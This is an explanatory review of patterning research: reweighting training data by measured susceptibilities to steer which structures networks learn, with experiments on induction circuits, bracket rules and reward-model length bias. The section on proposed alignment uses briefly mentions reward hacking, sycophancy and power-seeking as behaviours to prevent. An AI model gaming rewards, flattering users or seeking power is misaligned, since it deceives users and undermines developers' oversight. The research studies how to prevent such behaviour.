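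Weak modes also magnify measurement errors. Suppose a coupling strength is really 0.01 and researchers estimate it as 0.012. The factor $1/\sigma_a$ is then 83 instead of 100. The same error in a coupling strength of 1 would change the factor by only 0.002. If the true strength is zero but noise makes the estimate 0.001, the calculation multiplies part of the target by 1,000 along a pattern that has no effect. This is why Elliott and Murfet warn that the pseudo-inverse of an estimated matrix can be a poor estimate of the true pseudo-inverse, even when the matrix itself is accurate.

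Researchers can truncate the sum, which means dropping the modes whose coupling is too weak to measure. They can also use ridge regularisation, which replaces $1/\sigma_a$ with

$$\frac{\sigma_a}{\sigma_a^2 + r}$$

for some small positive $r$. With $r = 0.01$, a mode of strength 1 keeps 99% of its factor, while the factor for a mode of strength 0.01 drops from 100 to about 1. Elliott and Murfet show that the estimate then converges to the correct regularised answer as data accumulate. In exchange, the solution deliberately falls short of any part of the target that lies along a weak mode. Wang and colleagues used the plain pseudo-inverse for their reward model and did not investigate whether regularisation would have changed the result.

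### Targets that no reweighting can reach

Suppose both rows of the matrix were $(1, -1, 0)$. Every data change would then move the two coordinates by the same amount. For the target $(-1, +1)$, which lowers one coordinate and raises the other, the pseudo-inverse returns zero, meaning that no data change gets closer to the target than leaving the data as it is. For the target $(0, 1)$, it returns a change that raises both coordinates by $1/2$.

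A target can also have an exact solution that requires impractically large changes in weight. If the second row were $(1, -0.99, -0.01)$, reaching the target $(-1, +1)$ exactly would require the changes in weight for the second and third examples to differ by 200.

Whether a target is reachable depends on the available examples. A new kind of example adds a column to the matrix, and that column may change the two coordinates by different amounts. Adding observables makes a target harder to reach, because each one is another condition to meet. If the weight changes of three examples must sum to zero, only two of them can be chosen freely, so in general they cannot meet three conditions. A dataset with tens of thousands of examples can meet many more, provided that the examples affect the observables in different enough ways.

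The calculation does not limit side effects on observables left off the list, so even the smallest data change that produces the chosen effect can have a large effect on them. Researchers can protect a property by including it with a target change of zero, but only if they think of it beforehand.

### Choosing between two rules

In the bracket task, a network can reach perfect training accuracy by checking that the brackets nest properly, or only that there are as many opening brackets as closing ones. Wang and Murfet give each rule an observable, the rise in loss near a network that follows the rule. Apart from a constant, the observable's average is the estimated LLC. To favour nesting, they set a target of $(-\epsilon, +\epsilon)$, which lowers the estimate for the nesting rule and raises it for the counting rule.

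Write $\chi^{N}$ and $\chi^{C}$ for the rows of the nesting and counting rules, $a$ and $c$ for the sums of their squared entries, and $b$ for the sum of the products of matching entries. The equation then gives

$$dh = \frac{\epsilon}{ac - b^2}\Big[(a+b)\,\chi^{C} - (b+c)\,\chi^{N}\Big].$$

If the rows are uncorrelated ($b = 0$) and equally long ($a = c$), this is proportional to $\chi^{C} - \chi^{N}$, which Wang and Murfet call the susceptibility gap. In fact equal length is enough, because the formula then reduces to

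$$dh = \frac{\epsilon}{a-b}\,(\chi^{C} - \chi^{N}).$$

The correlation affects only how large the change has to be. When two rules respond to the data in nearly the same way, $b$ is close to $a$, and separating the rules takes a very large change.

If the lengths differ, the gap points somewhat in the wrong direction. In the worked example, the gap is $(0, 2, -2)$, which lowers the first coordinate by 2 but raises the second by 6. Wang and Murfet use the gap only as a starting point, to find the examples that best separate the two rules.

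Positive reweighting cannot change the exact LLC of a rule that fits the data perfectly, but adding new kinds of examples can, so the gap may be more useful for suggesting what to add than for setting weights.

### Small predictions and large changes

A model with one parameter shows how the linear prediction can go wrong when the change in the data is not small. Let the loss be $w^2/2$ on the original data and $2(w-1)^2$ on new data, and let the new data make up a share $h$ of the mixture. The best setting is

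$$w = \frac{4h}{1+3h},$$

whereas the linear prediction is $4h$. At a share of 1% the two nearly agree, at 0.039 and 0.040. At 50% the true value is 0.8 and the prediction is 2, twice what the model would learn from the new data alone. The direction is right but the size is badly wrong. With several coordinates, each can fall short by a different amount, so the combined response can also point away from the target.

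Wang and colleagues calculate that their reward-model targets required changes in the losses about as large as the losses themselves, well outside the range where the prediction is accurate. They conclude that the theory supplies only the direction of the data change, and that its usefulness for changes this large is an experimental finding. In one of the January experiments, the researchers designed the data to raise an estimated LLC, but it fell.

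Wang and Murfet compare their approach to coherent control in physics. Experimenters shine weak light on a molecule to find which of its vibrations respond, then drive those vibrations with strong laser pulses, sometimes hard enough to break chemical bonds. The comparison illustrates how a weak test can reveal where to push hard. Researchers still have to retrain a neural network at several strengths to find out how hard they can push it before the measured direction stops being useful.

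### Measuring one network to plan another's training

Researchers measure the susceptibilities in a network near the end of its training, but they use the corrected data to train a new network from scratch, which starts with none of the structure they measured. Data that strongly affect a finished circuit could therefore have little effect on whether that circuit forms. Even the finished network only roughly meets the theory's conditions, because training stops near, but not exactly at, a minimum of the loss.

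There is some evidence that measurements from one network carry over to others. Networks trained from different starting points had similar second modes, and Wang and colleagues found that weights calculated on one reward model also worked on others from the same family. Part of the matrix therefore seems to reflect the data rather than one set of parameters. This is encouraging for structures that training produces reliably, but less so when a network learns one of two rules by chance.

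Wang and Murfet plan to deal with the problem by adjusting the data during training. Researchers would measure the network, make a small correction to the data, train for a while and measure again. Each correction would be based on the network's current state and could stay closer to the range where the linear prediction holds. They suggest that corrections may be necessary only during short critical periods, after which the original data might be enough to finish a structure that has begun to form. Since structure in language models seems to develop on a logarithmic time scale, corrections could become less frequent as training goes on.

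These plans do not have results yet. Adjusting the data during training would make the linear approximation less of a problem, but researchers would have to measure networks that are not yet near a minimum of the loss. They would also have to know which response early in training leads to the structure they want when training ends.

### Coordinates and behaviour

Patterning can control a network's behaviour only if the structural coordinates capture what determines that behaviour. Wang and Murfet start from the hypothesis that the posterior around a trained network encodes its internal structure, which they call structural Bayesianism. Elliott and Murfet assume this in their derivation and cite a theoretical result about noisy Turing machines, simple idealised computers whose steps include some randomness. If such a machine has a controller and two subroutines that handle different symbols,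 this division appears as a simple pattern in its susceptibility matrix. The result supports the hypothesis for programs whose parts are known in advance, but doesn't show how well it holds for a language model.

A short list of averages can't capture everything the full posterior may encode. The small language model has 3 million parameters but only 16 head observables, which indicate how tightly the data constrain each head but not what it computes. A retrained network could therefore reach the target values by forming a different mechanism from the one the researchers wanted. They would have to check the mechanism with other methods, such as looking at where the heads attend. Wang and Murfet acknowledge that the link between their observables and later behaviour, including safety, needs more study.

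### Saying which structure is wanted

The equation needs a target, and so far researchers have obtained targets in three ways. For the induction circuit, they used a mode that earlier work had matched to a known mechanism. For the brackets, they used trained networks that followed each rule. For the reward model, they used losses on a benchmark that separates good answers from merely long or heavily formatted ones.

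All three depend on knowing a lot about the problem in advance. Wang and Murfet changed the outcome of the bracket task using only strings that both rules classify identically, but they had to test the networks on strings where the rules disagree to learn which rule each one followed. Without that test, they could have measured 30 networks without learning which rows of the matrix to raise and which to lower. The method does not yet solve Hoogland's harder case, in which nobody knows where two solutions will differ.

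Wang and Murfet say that specifying desirable structures is nontrivial, but suggest it may be easier than conveying good behaviour through training data alone. They propose writing requirements as constraints on posterior averages. Developers could also measure how susceptibilities in known cases of misaligned behaviour differ from those of well-behaved networks, and use the differences as targets.

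Wang and colleagues add that developers can refine a target after seeing its side effects. Their first reward-model target treated all types of prompt alike and caused a large side effect on one type. A more detailed target mostly avoided it. This refinement works when a benchmark reveals the side effect. They expect sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and reward hacking (scoring well without doing what the developers intended) to be harder to specify, because both are more closely tied to signs of real quality.

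### Proposed uses in AI alignment

Wang and Murfet describe several possible uses in alignment and stress that all are prospective. The most direct is to make unwanted solutions more complex. If a reward model scores long answers higher, or an agent heads for the corner instead of the cheese, developers would find the training examples that most increase the complexity of this shortcut relative to the intended solution, and give them more weight. This proposal is the closest to the bracket experiment and, like it, requires a trained network for each solution.

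They extend the argument to instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals would all find it useful to acquire resources or control. They suggest that because such behaviour helps in so many environments, it may be simpler to represent than the best policy for any one task, and the posterior could then favour it. If power-seeking corresponds to an identifiable structure, developers could choose data that keep that structure from forming. Nobody has yet identified such a structure with susceptibilities.

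They also propose limiting what a network may respond to. For honesty, for instance, no component should respond to patterns of deception in the data. For robustness, a network's computations should not differ much between two chosen distributions. They argue that deleting examples may not achieve this, because one pattern can be spread over many examples that also carry other patterns. The decomposition into modes could show how to weaken one pattern while disturbing the rest as little as possible.

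The honesty constraint needs more work even as a proposal. A network that did not respond to deception at all might also be unable to recognise it. In addition, the fundamental equation describes changes in averages, whereas this constraint concerns a response, which is a covariance. To reduce a response, researchers would have to measure how the covariance changes with the data, which the susceptibility matrix does not capture.

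As a more immediate step, Wang and colleagues suggest choosing observables that measure the behaviour of the language model trained with the reward model's scores, and targeting reward hacking in that behaviour directly. A reward model matters mainly because developers use its scores for this training.

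## The first experiments on small models, January 2026

Wang and Murfet ran two main tests of patterning. In the first, they tried to speed up or prevent the formation of the induction circuit in a small language model. In the second, they tried to control which of two rules a network would learn for judging strings of brackets. The results bear on two questions the theory leaves open: whether gradient descent responds to the data as the posterior does, and whether a finished network can help predict how a new one will develop.

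### The induction circuit

The language model was a two-layer network with 3 million parameters. Baker and colleagues had already matched the second mode of its susceptibility matrix to the induction circuit. Wang and Murfet scored each token by its position along the second principal component of the 16 heads' susceptibilities. Tokens that continue a repeated sequence tend to have strongly negative scores. For example, in an abstract about mice that lack the enzyme cytosolic phospholipase A2alpha, rare biological terms have strongly negative scores only from their second appearance, when the model can copy them from earlier in the text.

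A token with score $s$ then received the weight

$$\rho(s) = \begin{cases} a & \text{if } s < -2, \\ 1 + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-a)\,s & \text{if } -2 \le s \le 0, \\ 1 & \text{if } s > 0, \end{cases}$$

where $a$ was 0, 1, 2 or 4. A token with a score of −1, for example, counts half as much as normal when $a$ is 0 and 2.5 times as much when $a$ is 4.

The measurements took about 500 times as much computation as training the model, so they covered only enough text for about 4,000 training steps. The new networks trained on this text repeatedly, up to about step 20,000, well past the point where the circuit normally forms. Each value of $a$ had four training runs. The runs with $a = 1$ repeated the same text without reweighting, so they are a fair baseline.

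To detect the circuit, Wang and Murfet used two scores that Catherine Olsson and colleagues introduced in 2022. The prefix-matching score measures how strongly a head attends to the token that followed the previous occurrence of the current token, as an induction head does. The previous-token score measures how strongly a head attends to the token just before the current one, as the circuit's first-layer heads must.

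When $a$ was 0, induction heads hardly formed at all, and the heads' susceptibilities to induction patterns ended at about a tenth of their baseline values. Some trace of the circuit was to be expected because tokens with scores between −2 and 0 still counted in part. When $a$ was 2 or 4, the circuit formed earlier and the prefix-matching scores ended higher. Baseline networks typically had one induction head and sometimes two, while those with $a = 4$ often had three. Previous-token heads followed a similar pattern.

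The second principal component's share of the variance gives another indication of how far a network separates induction patterns from other text. These figures come from one run at each setting:

| Weight $a$ on the strongest induction tokens | First component | Second component |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97.07% | 0.98% |
| 1 (baseline) | 94.13% | 2.96% |
| 2 | 94.48% | 2.88% |
| 4 | 95.84% | 2.16% |

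The share falls by two thirds when the circuit is missing, which agrees with the attention scores. But it does not rise when the circuit is stronger, and at $a = 4$ it is lower than in the baseline, even though these networks had more induction heads. The share is therefore a reasonable sign of whether the circuit exists but a poor measure of its strength.

This is good evidence that the scores pick out text that matters for the circuit's formation. Scores from one finished network were used to change the development of others, which partly addresses the concern about using measurements of one network to plan another's training. The effect was in the expected direction at both strengths of amplification, and the timing and the number of heads changed together.

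This experiment is a looser test of the patterning equation. The second component contrasts induction patterns with word endings, so an exact solution that strengthens the circuit would give more weight to induction patterns and less to word endings. If it doubled the weight of a token with a score of −2, it would reduce the weight of a token with a score of +2 to zero. Wang and Murfet applied only half of the calculated pattern, leaving every token with a positive score at its normal weight. They also note that the component separates the circuit cleanly from the other heads only after each head's susceptibilities are rescaled to a common spread. In the raw matrix, it mostly separates first-layer heads from second-layer heads.

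The result can also be explained without the Bayesian theory. If repeated sequences no longer count in the loss, gradient descent is unlikely to build a circuit for continuing them, and if they count four times, it is more likely to. Baker and colleagues already had a simple definition of an induction pattern, a repeated pair of tokens that is otherwise rare. An obvious comparison would have been a network trained with extra weight on tokens that fit this definition. Without it, we can't tell whether the tokens chosen using susceptibilities were better than those a short search program would have found.

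The intervention also affected other patterns. In the network with $a = 0$, susceptibilities to word parts, word endings, numbers and opening brackets all differed somewhat from the baseline. In the networks with $a = 2$ and $a = 4$, they stayed closer to the baseline. On the original text, the baseline network had the lowest loss and the network with $a = 0$ had the highest, again with one run per setting. The loss curves separated from the baseline around when the circuit would normally form, except at $a = 4$, where the separation came sooner. A stronger induction circuit therefore did not make a better language model, which isn't surprising because the reweighted networks were trained to minimise a different average loss from the one used to evaluate them.

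### Edits to the spacing fin

Wang and Murfet also retrained the language model on their two hand-edited versions of the text, made without solving the patterning equation. They then looked for changes in the map that had shown the spacing fin, a group of spaces and newlines ordered by how many similar tokens come before them.

In one version, they had shortened the runs of spaces. After retraining, the tokens that had made up the fin moved towards the tail of the map and spread out. The new network had a slightly higher loss than the original network on the original text, but nearly the same loss on the edited text. The edit therefore seems to have harmed the network's predictions mostly within long runs of spaces, although susceptibilities to numbers also changed.

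In the other, they had added long runs of closing curly brackets. A new fin grew from the head of the map, with brackets arranged by how many others came before them. The loss on the original text hardly changed. Growing a structure is a more demanding test than removing one, but it is unclear how much of the fin came from retraining. The new map shows the edited text, which contains long runs of brackets, while the original network's map shows the original text, which has far fewer. A fin made of long runs could hardly have appeared on the original map, whatever that network had learned. Plotting the original network's responses to the edited text would separate the effect of retraining from the effect of the different text.

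### Two rules for brackets

For their second main test, Wang and Murfet needed a task with two known solutions. They took one from *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025), in which Li, Kaufmann and colleagues trained 270 small transformers to label strings of brackets true or false.

Each string traces a path that starts at height zero and goes up one step for each opening bracket and down one for each closing bracket. The counting rule, which Li and colleagues call Equal-Count, labels a string true if the path ends at zero. The nesting rule, which they call Nested, also requires that the path never go below zero, so every closing bracket matches an earlier opening one.

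| String | Heights along the path | Counting rule | Nesting rule | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `(()())` | 1, 2, 1, 2, 1, 0 | True | True | Training |
| `(()(((` | 1, 2, 1, 2, 3, 4 | False | False | Training |
| `())(()` | 1, 0, −1, 0, 1, 0 | True | False | Test only |

The training set contains 200,000 strings of up to 40 brackets. Half satisfy both rules and half satisfy neither. The rules disagree only on strings with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets in the wrong order. The training set excludes all such strings, so its labels fit both rules equally well.

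The out-of-distribution test consists of 1,000 of the omitted strings, all of which are false under the nesting rule. Li and colleagues score the test by that rule, so a network that follows the counting rule accepts every string and scores 0, while one that follows the nesting rule rejects every string and scores 1.

All 270 networks reached at least 99% accuracy on strings like those in training, but their test scores depended heavily on depth:

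| Layers | Networks | Test accuracy of exactly 0 | Test accuracy of at least 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 61 | 0 |
| 2 | 90 | 0 | 15 |
| 3 | 90 | 5 | 13 |

Only three networks rejected every test string. Networks usually learn the counting rule exactly or the nesting rule approximately, and many score somewhere in between. Another 18 networks, all with one layer and no weight decay (a penalty on large parameters), judged the test strings by their first bracket alone. They scored about 0.55 because about 55% of the test strings begin with a closing bracket. They did not use this shortcut on ordinary strings, where it would have failed on half of the false ones. Li and colleagues suspect that the networks picked up the shortcut early in training and later learned to override it only on familiar kinds of input.

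Weight decay made the counting rule more common in networks with one or three layers, but the nesting rule more common in those with two. This suggests that neither rule is simpler for transformers in general, which fits the claim that the LLC measures simplicity relative to a particular network. Changing only the random starting values or the order of the data could shift test accuracy by more than 90 percentage points. The nesting rule tended to appear late, often long after a network had mastered the training distribution.

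Li and colleagues tested whether they could tell which rule a network had learned from its internal structure, without using the test strings. They looked for attention heads that distinguish the positions where the path is below zero from the rest. Among the two- and three-layer networks, 96% of those that showed such a head on ordinary strings scored above 0.5 on the test, but about a third of the networks that scored that high had no such head. In a second task, 79 transformers learned to turn English statements into questions. They could move either the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary to the front, and a similar kind of attention head again predicted which one they would move in unfamiliar sentences.

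But a head whose presence predicts that a network follows a rule may not help the network follow it. When the researchers forced all heads to spread their attention evenly, networks with one type of bracket-tracking head followed the nesting rule less closely, as expected, but networks with the more common type followed it more closely. A developer who used patterning to strengthen the more common type, because it is associated with following the nesting rule, might make the network follow the rule less closely. Wang and Murfet avoided this problem by targeting the LLC of the whole network.

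### Weighting by the susceptibility gap

Wang and Murfet chose strings by their susceptibility gap, $\chi^C - \chi^N$, instead of using the full equation. Giving more weight to strings with a large positive gap should favour the nesting rule, and giving more weight to those with a large negative gap should favour the counting rule. The two methods agree exactly when the two rows of susceptibilities have equal length.

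When the rows differ in length, the shortcut can be inaccurate. If the rows are uncorrelated and the nesting row is twice as long as the counting row, the exact answer is proportional to $4\chi^C - \chi^N$, so the shortcut gives the nesting row four times too much weight relative to the counting row. The paper doesn't report the lengths of the measured rows or their correlation.

To measure the gap, Wang and Murfet took 30 of the 270 networks, with two or three layers, four heads per layer and moderate weight decay. They chose this group because it included networks following each rule and because training and sampling were reasonably stable. They computed the susceptibilities of 1,024 training strings in each network. They then averaged these susceptibilities over the three networks with the highest test accuracies (0.911 to 0.915) for the nesting rule, and over the three with the lowest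 (0.000, 0.001 and 0.111) for the counting rule.

This is a practical approximation to the theory, in which both rules are regions of a single parameter space. One of the six networks had two layers and the others had three, so their parameters do not all belong to the same space. The three networks used as examples of the nesting rule were the best available, but they accepted almost one in ten test strings that they should have rejected.

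### Almost nested and almost equal strings

The strings that most raise the complexity of the nesting rule relative to the counting rule would nest properly without the two extra closing brackets at the end, as in `(()())))`. Wang and Murfet call them "almost nested". At the other extreme, the strings with the largest gaps were true ones with no obvious common feature. The researchers instead used false strings that were nearly as extreme and easier to describe. These "almost equal" strings, such as `))(()))(`, have two too many brackets of one kind, and their paths spend more time below zero than above it.

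They then wrote programs to generate more strings of each type and built two new training sets:

| | Almost Nested | Almost Equal |
|---|---|---|
| Different strings generated | 18,300 | 19,000 |
| Copies of each | 2 | 4 |
| Strings added | 36,600 | 76,000 |
| Original false strings removed at random | 36,600 | 67,100 |
| Size of the new training set | 200,000 | 208,900 |

Both rules label all the added strings false, so neither dataset contains direct evidence against either rule. This makes the experiment a real test of Hoogland's idea of choosing between two rules using examples that both get right. It tests the equation less directly, because the measurements identified a handful of strings, people described what those strings had in common, and a program generated thousands that fit the description. The design did not use the strings with the strongest measured effect in one direction.

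The two types also show what the measurements contributed. Both are equally near misses for the counting rule, because their counts differ by two, the smallest nonzero difference when the number of brackets is even. An almost nested string is also a near miss for the nesting rule, because its path goes below zero only at the last two brackets. Someone choosing by eye might expect it to be hard for both rules and not know which it would favour. An almost equal string breaks the nesting rule early and often, so it is hard to judge by counting but easy to judge by nesting. Without any measurements, a person could think of giving a network more strings like this.

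### What the retrained networks learned

Wang and Murfet trained 100 new networks on each dataset, combining 10 sets of random starting values with 10 orderings of the data. On the original data, the mean test accuracy was 0.310. Most networks followed the counting rule, and a smaller group followed the nesting rule.

On Almost Nested data, the mean fell to 0.004, and all 100 networks ended with the counting rule. Changing 18% of the training set to strings that make nesting more complex was enough to eliminate nesting as an outcome, even though every label was still consistent with both rules.

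On Almost Equal data, the mean rose from 0.310 to 0.497. This closed a little over a quarter of the gap to 1, even though the added strings made up 36% of the training set, twice the share in the other case. If we treat the runs as independent, the rise is at least 2.7 times its standard error, so chance is an unlikely explanation. However, the runs share starting values and orderings, so the comparison is somewhat weaker than one based on 200 separate runs.

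Wang and Murfet attribute the difference in strength to how rare each kind of string was originally. Of 100,000 strings generated at random, about 500 are almost nested and about 3,700 are almost equal. The new datasets therefore contain roughly 70 times as many almost nested false strings as before, but only about 20 times as many almost equal ones. The explanation is plausible, but they did not test it by varying these amounts. There was also more room to shift networks toward the nesting rule, because the counting rule was already the usual outcome and very few of the original 270 networks had learned the nesting rule completely.

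A mean of 0.497 could come from half of the networks following the nesting rule, or from many networks following it partly. Wang and Murfet report that more networks implemented nesting, but some may have learned to judge strings by the first bracket alone. By their description, the generating program compares the time spent below and above zero at every step of the path, so an almost equal string has to start with a closing bracket. Adding 76,000 such strings makes the first bracket a much better clue to the label. Using only that clue would get 75% of the original training strings right and about 92% of the new ones. The same shortcut gave some of the earlier one-layer networks a test accuracy of 0.55. Li and colleagues never found it in deeper networks, but those had trained on data where it was less useful. Checking which test strings the new networks reject would settle whether some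 of them use it.

### The prediction that failed

As well as the final outcome, the theory predicts that Almost Nested data raises the LLC of networks that follow the nesting rule, and that Almost Equal data raises it for those that follow the counting rule. To test this, Wang and Murfet estimated the LLC for 15 of the original three-layer networks on all three datasets.

The first prediction held on Almost Nested data, where the estimates rose substantially for networks with high test accuracy and hardly changed for those with low accuracy. The second failed, because the estimates on Almost Equal data fell for every kind of network, and fell much further for the nesting rule than for the counting rule. The comparison between the two rules still moved in favour of nesting, as did the retrained networks. The researchers had expected the strings to cause this shift by making counting more complex,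 but the strings made nesting simpler instead.

Wang and Murfet suggest that the change in the data was too large for a linear prediction. This may be right, but the shortcut could produce the same pattern even if the linear prediction were perfect. Let $a$ be the sum of squares for the nesting row, $c$ the sum for the counting row and $b$ the sum of their products. Changing the data in proportion to the gap, $\chi^C - \chi^N$, then moves the two coordinates by

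$$d\mu^C = c - b, \qquad d\mu^N = b - a.$$

If $a$ is 4, $b$ is 1.5 and $c$ is 1, the counting coordinate falls by 0.5 and the nesting coordinate by 2.5. Changing the data in the opposite direction raises them by the same amounts. The researchers saw these patterns in their experiments. On Almost Equal data, both coordinates fell, and nesting fell further. On Almost Nested data, nesting rose while counting hardly moved. To produce these patterns, it is enough that the two rules respond to the data in similar ways and that the nesting rule responds more strongly.

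A large gap shows only that a string affects the two rules differently. The gap favours nesting when a string raises only the counting rule's LLC, but also when it lowers both LLCs and lowers the nesting rule's more. The measured susceptibilities of the 1,024 strings would show which of these the almost equal strings do. If this explanation is correct, solving the full equation instead of using the gap would have avoided the error.

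The measurement method may also have contributed. The 15 networks had been trained on the original data, so they may not have been at a minimum of the loss on the new data. If a small change to the parameters can lower the new loss, the sampler will move to parameters with lower loss, and the LLC estimate will be too low.

A similar doubt applies to the case that worked. The LLC settles the choice between two rules only if their losses are equal. The exact rules meet this condition, but the trained networks follow the nesting rule only approximately. Almost nested strings made up a tiny part of the original data, so a network could misjudge many of them and still have an accuracy above 99%. If networks of the nesting type did this more often than those of the counting type, adding 36,600 such strings would favour counting simply because its loss was lower. The rise in the LLC would then not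 be the main cause of the result. Comparing the original networks' losses on these strings would separate the two explanations, but the paper does not report them.

### Missing comparisons and independent tests

The bracket experiment shows that a developer can change which rule a model learns by using only training examples on which the rules agree. Models could be steered almost completely towards the counting rule, but only partly towards the nesting rule. This result is stronger than the change to the induction circuit because accuracy on the training distribution would not have revealed which rule a model had learned.

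But the researchers needed networks of both kinds beforehand. If every training run produced the unwanted rule, they would have no network from which to measure the wanted one. The attention heads that Li and colleagues found could partly replace the test strings that tell the two kinds apart. On networks whose depth and weight decay did not appear in the examples used for fitting, a prediction based on these heads ranked a random nesting network above a random network of the other kind 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But finding such heads also requires knowing the nesting rule.

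Wang and Murfet do not compare their method of choosing strings with any simpler one. They could have picked the strings on which the two kinds of network differ most in loss, used ordinary influence functions, or asked a person to suggest near misses. They also include no control dataset in which random false strings replace the generated ones in the same numbers. This control matters because copying strings makes the data less varied. The Almost Equal set has at most about 152,000 different strings, compared with 200,000 in the original. The experiments show that the selected data worked, but not how much of the effect depended on susceptibilities.

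The paper appeared at ICML 2026, a major machine-learning conference. No independent group seems to have published a replication or a reply. In their later paper on reward models, Wang and colleagues describe the January work as limited to small transformers on synthetic tasks. That description is a little unfair, since the work included a language model trained on real text.

Hitchcock and colleagues came closest to a further test, though they did not try to select one rule over another. They used susceptibilities to choose which grid densities to emphasise when training a network on a task about connected clusters. Their results depended heavily on what they measured. The susceptibility of the whole loss mainly reflected how well the network had adapted to the range of densities in its training data. It pointed to the sparser grids that helped in retraining only when they restricted the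 measurement to critical cells, which must be filled for the cluster to reach the top.

An independent test of the bracket result would take fairly little effort and computing time. Li and colleagues have released all 270 networks with their data and code, and training them and a set of recurrent networks for comparison took about 25 hours on a single high-end graphics processor.

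## Correcting biases in reward models, September 2026

In September 2026 Wang and colleagues applied patterning to a reward model with 9 billion parameters, 3,000 times as many as the language model in the induction experiment. They tried to reduce its bias towards long and heavily formatted answers. They treat this bias as a test for alignment, because developers who cannot control something so simple have little reason to expect that they can control anything more serious.

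### How a reward model learns from preferences

Developers use reward models to teach language models qualities that are hard to write down as rules. People, or other models, compare two responses to the same prompt and choose the better one. The reward model learns to predict these choices by giving each response a score. Developers then train the language model to produce responses that score highly. They also use the scores to pick the best of several responses.

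Most reward models learn from the formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things by comparing them in pairs. If the chosen response scores $r^+$ and the rejected one $r^-$, the model's probability for the actual choice is

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r^+ - r^-)}},$$

and the loss on the pair is $-\log p$. With scores of 2 for the chosen response and 1 for the rejected one, the probability is 0.73 and the loss 0.31. With the scores the other way round, the probability is 0.27 and the loss 1.31. Equal scores give a loss of 0.69. Only the difference matters, so adding 10 to every score changes nothing.

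Training with this loss teaches the reward model to use any feature that helps predict the choice. In open preference datasets, the longer response is chosen in 56% to 63% of pairs, according to figures that Wang and colleagues take from a 2024 study by Prasann Singhal and others. Reward models trained on such data turn this mild imbalance into a strong link between length and score. A language model trained on the scores can then raise its score more by writing longer responses than by being right.

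### Separating style from correctness

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of a reward model scoring three answers about Schrödinger's cat. A correct answer, which said that the thought experiment illustrates quantum superposition, scored 4.48. Changing "superposition" to "entanglement" made the answer wrong but lowered its score only to 4.47. Adding a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the wrong answer raised its score to 4.66. By the formula above, these scores imply a 46% chance that the correct answer beats the longer wrong one.

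Their benchmark, RM-Bench, applies this kind of test to 1,327 prompts in chat, code, maths and safety. Each prompt has a correct and an incorrect response, and in most cases the same language model wrote both, so a difference in writing ability does not give the answer away. Each response comes in three styles: short, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown formatting such as headings and bold type. Pairing every correct version with every incorrect one gives nine comparisons per prompt, which fall into three splits:

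| Split | Styles compared | Accuracy of a model that scores only style |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | The correct response is longer or more formatted | 100% |
| Normal | Both responses have the same style | About 50% |
| Hard | The incorrect response is longer or more formatted | 0% |

A model that ignored style would do about equally well on all three, provided the rewriting preserved the content. The gap between Easy and Hard therefore measures the bias, while accuracy on Normal shows how well the model judges content. Liu and colleagues tested nearly 40 reward models. The best overall was 89.0% accurate on Easy, 74.7% on Normal and 46.6% on Hard, where random guessing would score 50%. On the Hard comparisons in maths and code, it was right less than a third of the time.

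### Biases in recent reward models

Newer reward models have other faults, some caused by attempts to remove the old ones. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested four recent models and an older one on school maths problems, pairing a wrong answer with either a concise or a wordy correct answer. The older model did much better when the correct answer was wordy, but several of the newer ones did worse, scoring a short wrong answer above a long correct one. Fein and colleagues attribute this to training data curated to remove the preference for length.

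All five models also preferred confident wrong answers to wrong answers that expressed doubt. When a user suggested a wrong answer to a question that the model could otherwise judge correctly, the model favored that answer between 24% and 63% of the time. Fein and colleagues reduced the biases about length, doubt and the order of answers by removing a single direction from the model's activations. This method did not work for agreement with users, because reducing agreement with wrong suggestions also reduced agreement with correct ones or caused other losses.

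Looking for known faults can miss unfamiliar ones, so Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, used language models to propose biases and test them by rewriting responses. They studied Skywork-V2-8B, which at the time led RewardBench 2, a general benchmark for reward models. On new prompts, they confirmed 10 of 17 candidate biases, meaning that the reward model preferred a feature that a separate language model judged to be worse. One was a preference for three spaces between words in answers about politics. Preferences can also depend on the prompt. The reward model was indifferent to lists over a broad mixture of prompts but strongly preferred them in how-to guides.

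These studies show that a reward model can rank first on a benchmark and still have serious biases. They also suggest that a correction may go wrong if it treats all kinds of prompts alike, as happened in the first patterning experiment on reward models.

### From benchmark losses to training weights

Wang and colleagues trained Gemma 2 9B Instruct, a language model from Google, as a reward model on the public dataset Skywork-Reward-Preference v0.2. They analyzed 74,508 of the dataset's 77,012 pairs, excluding the rest because truncation had made the two responses identical. The reward model had the usual bias, with an accuracy of 87.6% on Easy and 42.4% on Hard.

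They then estimated the susceptibility matrix by sampling parameter settings near the trained ones. The observables are the losses on the splits of RM-Bench, so the matrix has a row for each loss and a column for each training pair. This took about 2,000 hours of computing on Nvidia B200 data-centre processors.

In the work on the induction circuit, each row belonged to an attention head, and the researchers measured the effect of varying that head alone. Here each entry predicts how one training pair affects performance on other data, without isolating any component. This makes it almost the same as the Bayesian influence function of Kreer and colleagues, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their method can be read as choosing data by influence. The change lets researchers define the target with a benchmark even if no available model has the desired behaviour, whereas the bracket experiment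 required trained networks that already followed each rule.

They used two main targets. The simpler one has three observables, the losses on Easy, Normal and Hard, and asks for changes in the proportions

$$d\mu_3 = (2, -1, -2).$$

It raises the Easy loss on purpose, because style helps the model on the Easy split, and a model that relies less on style will lose some of that help. The finer target has fifteen observables, one for each of the three splits in each of five domains. Safety is divided into two of these domains, one for prompts that a model should refuse and one for prompts that it should answer. In each domain, the finer target raises the Easy loss and lowers the Hard loss by the same amount, while holding the Normal loss fixed.

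They used the patterning equation to turn each target into a weight for every training pair, with a strength $\alpha$ of 250 for the simpler target and 350 for the finer one. These values look large only because of how the researchers scaled the equation. At a strength of 250, the linear prediction is that the Easy loss rises by about 2 and the Hard loss falls by about 2, but these changes are far too large to take literally.

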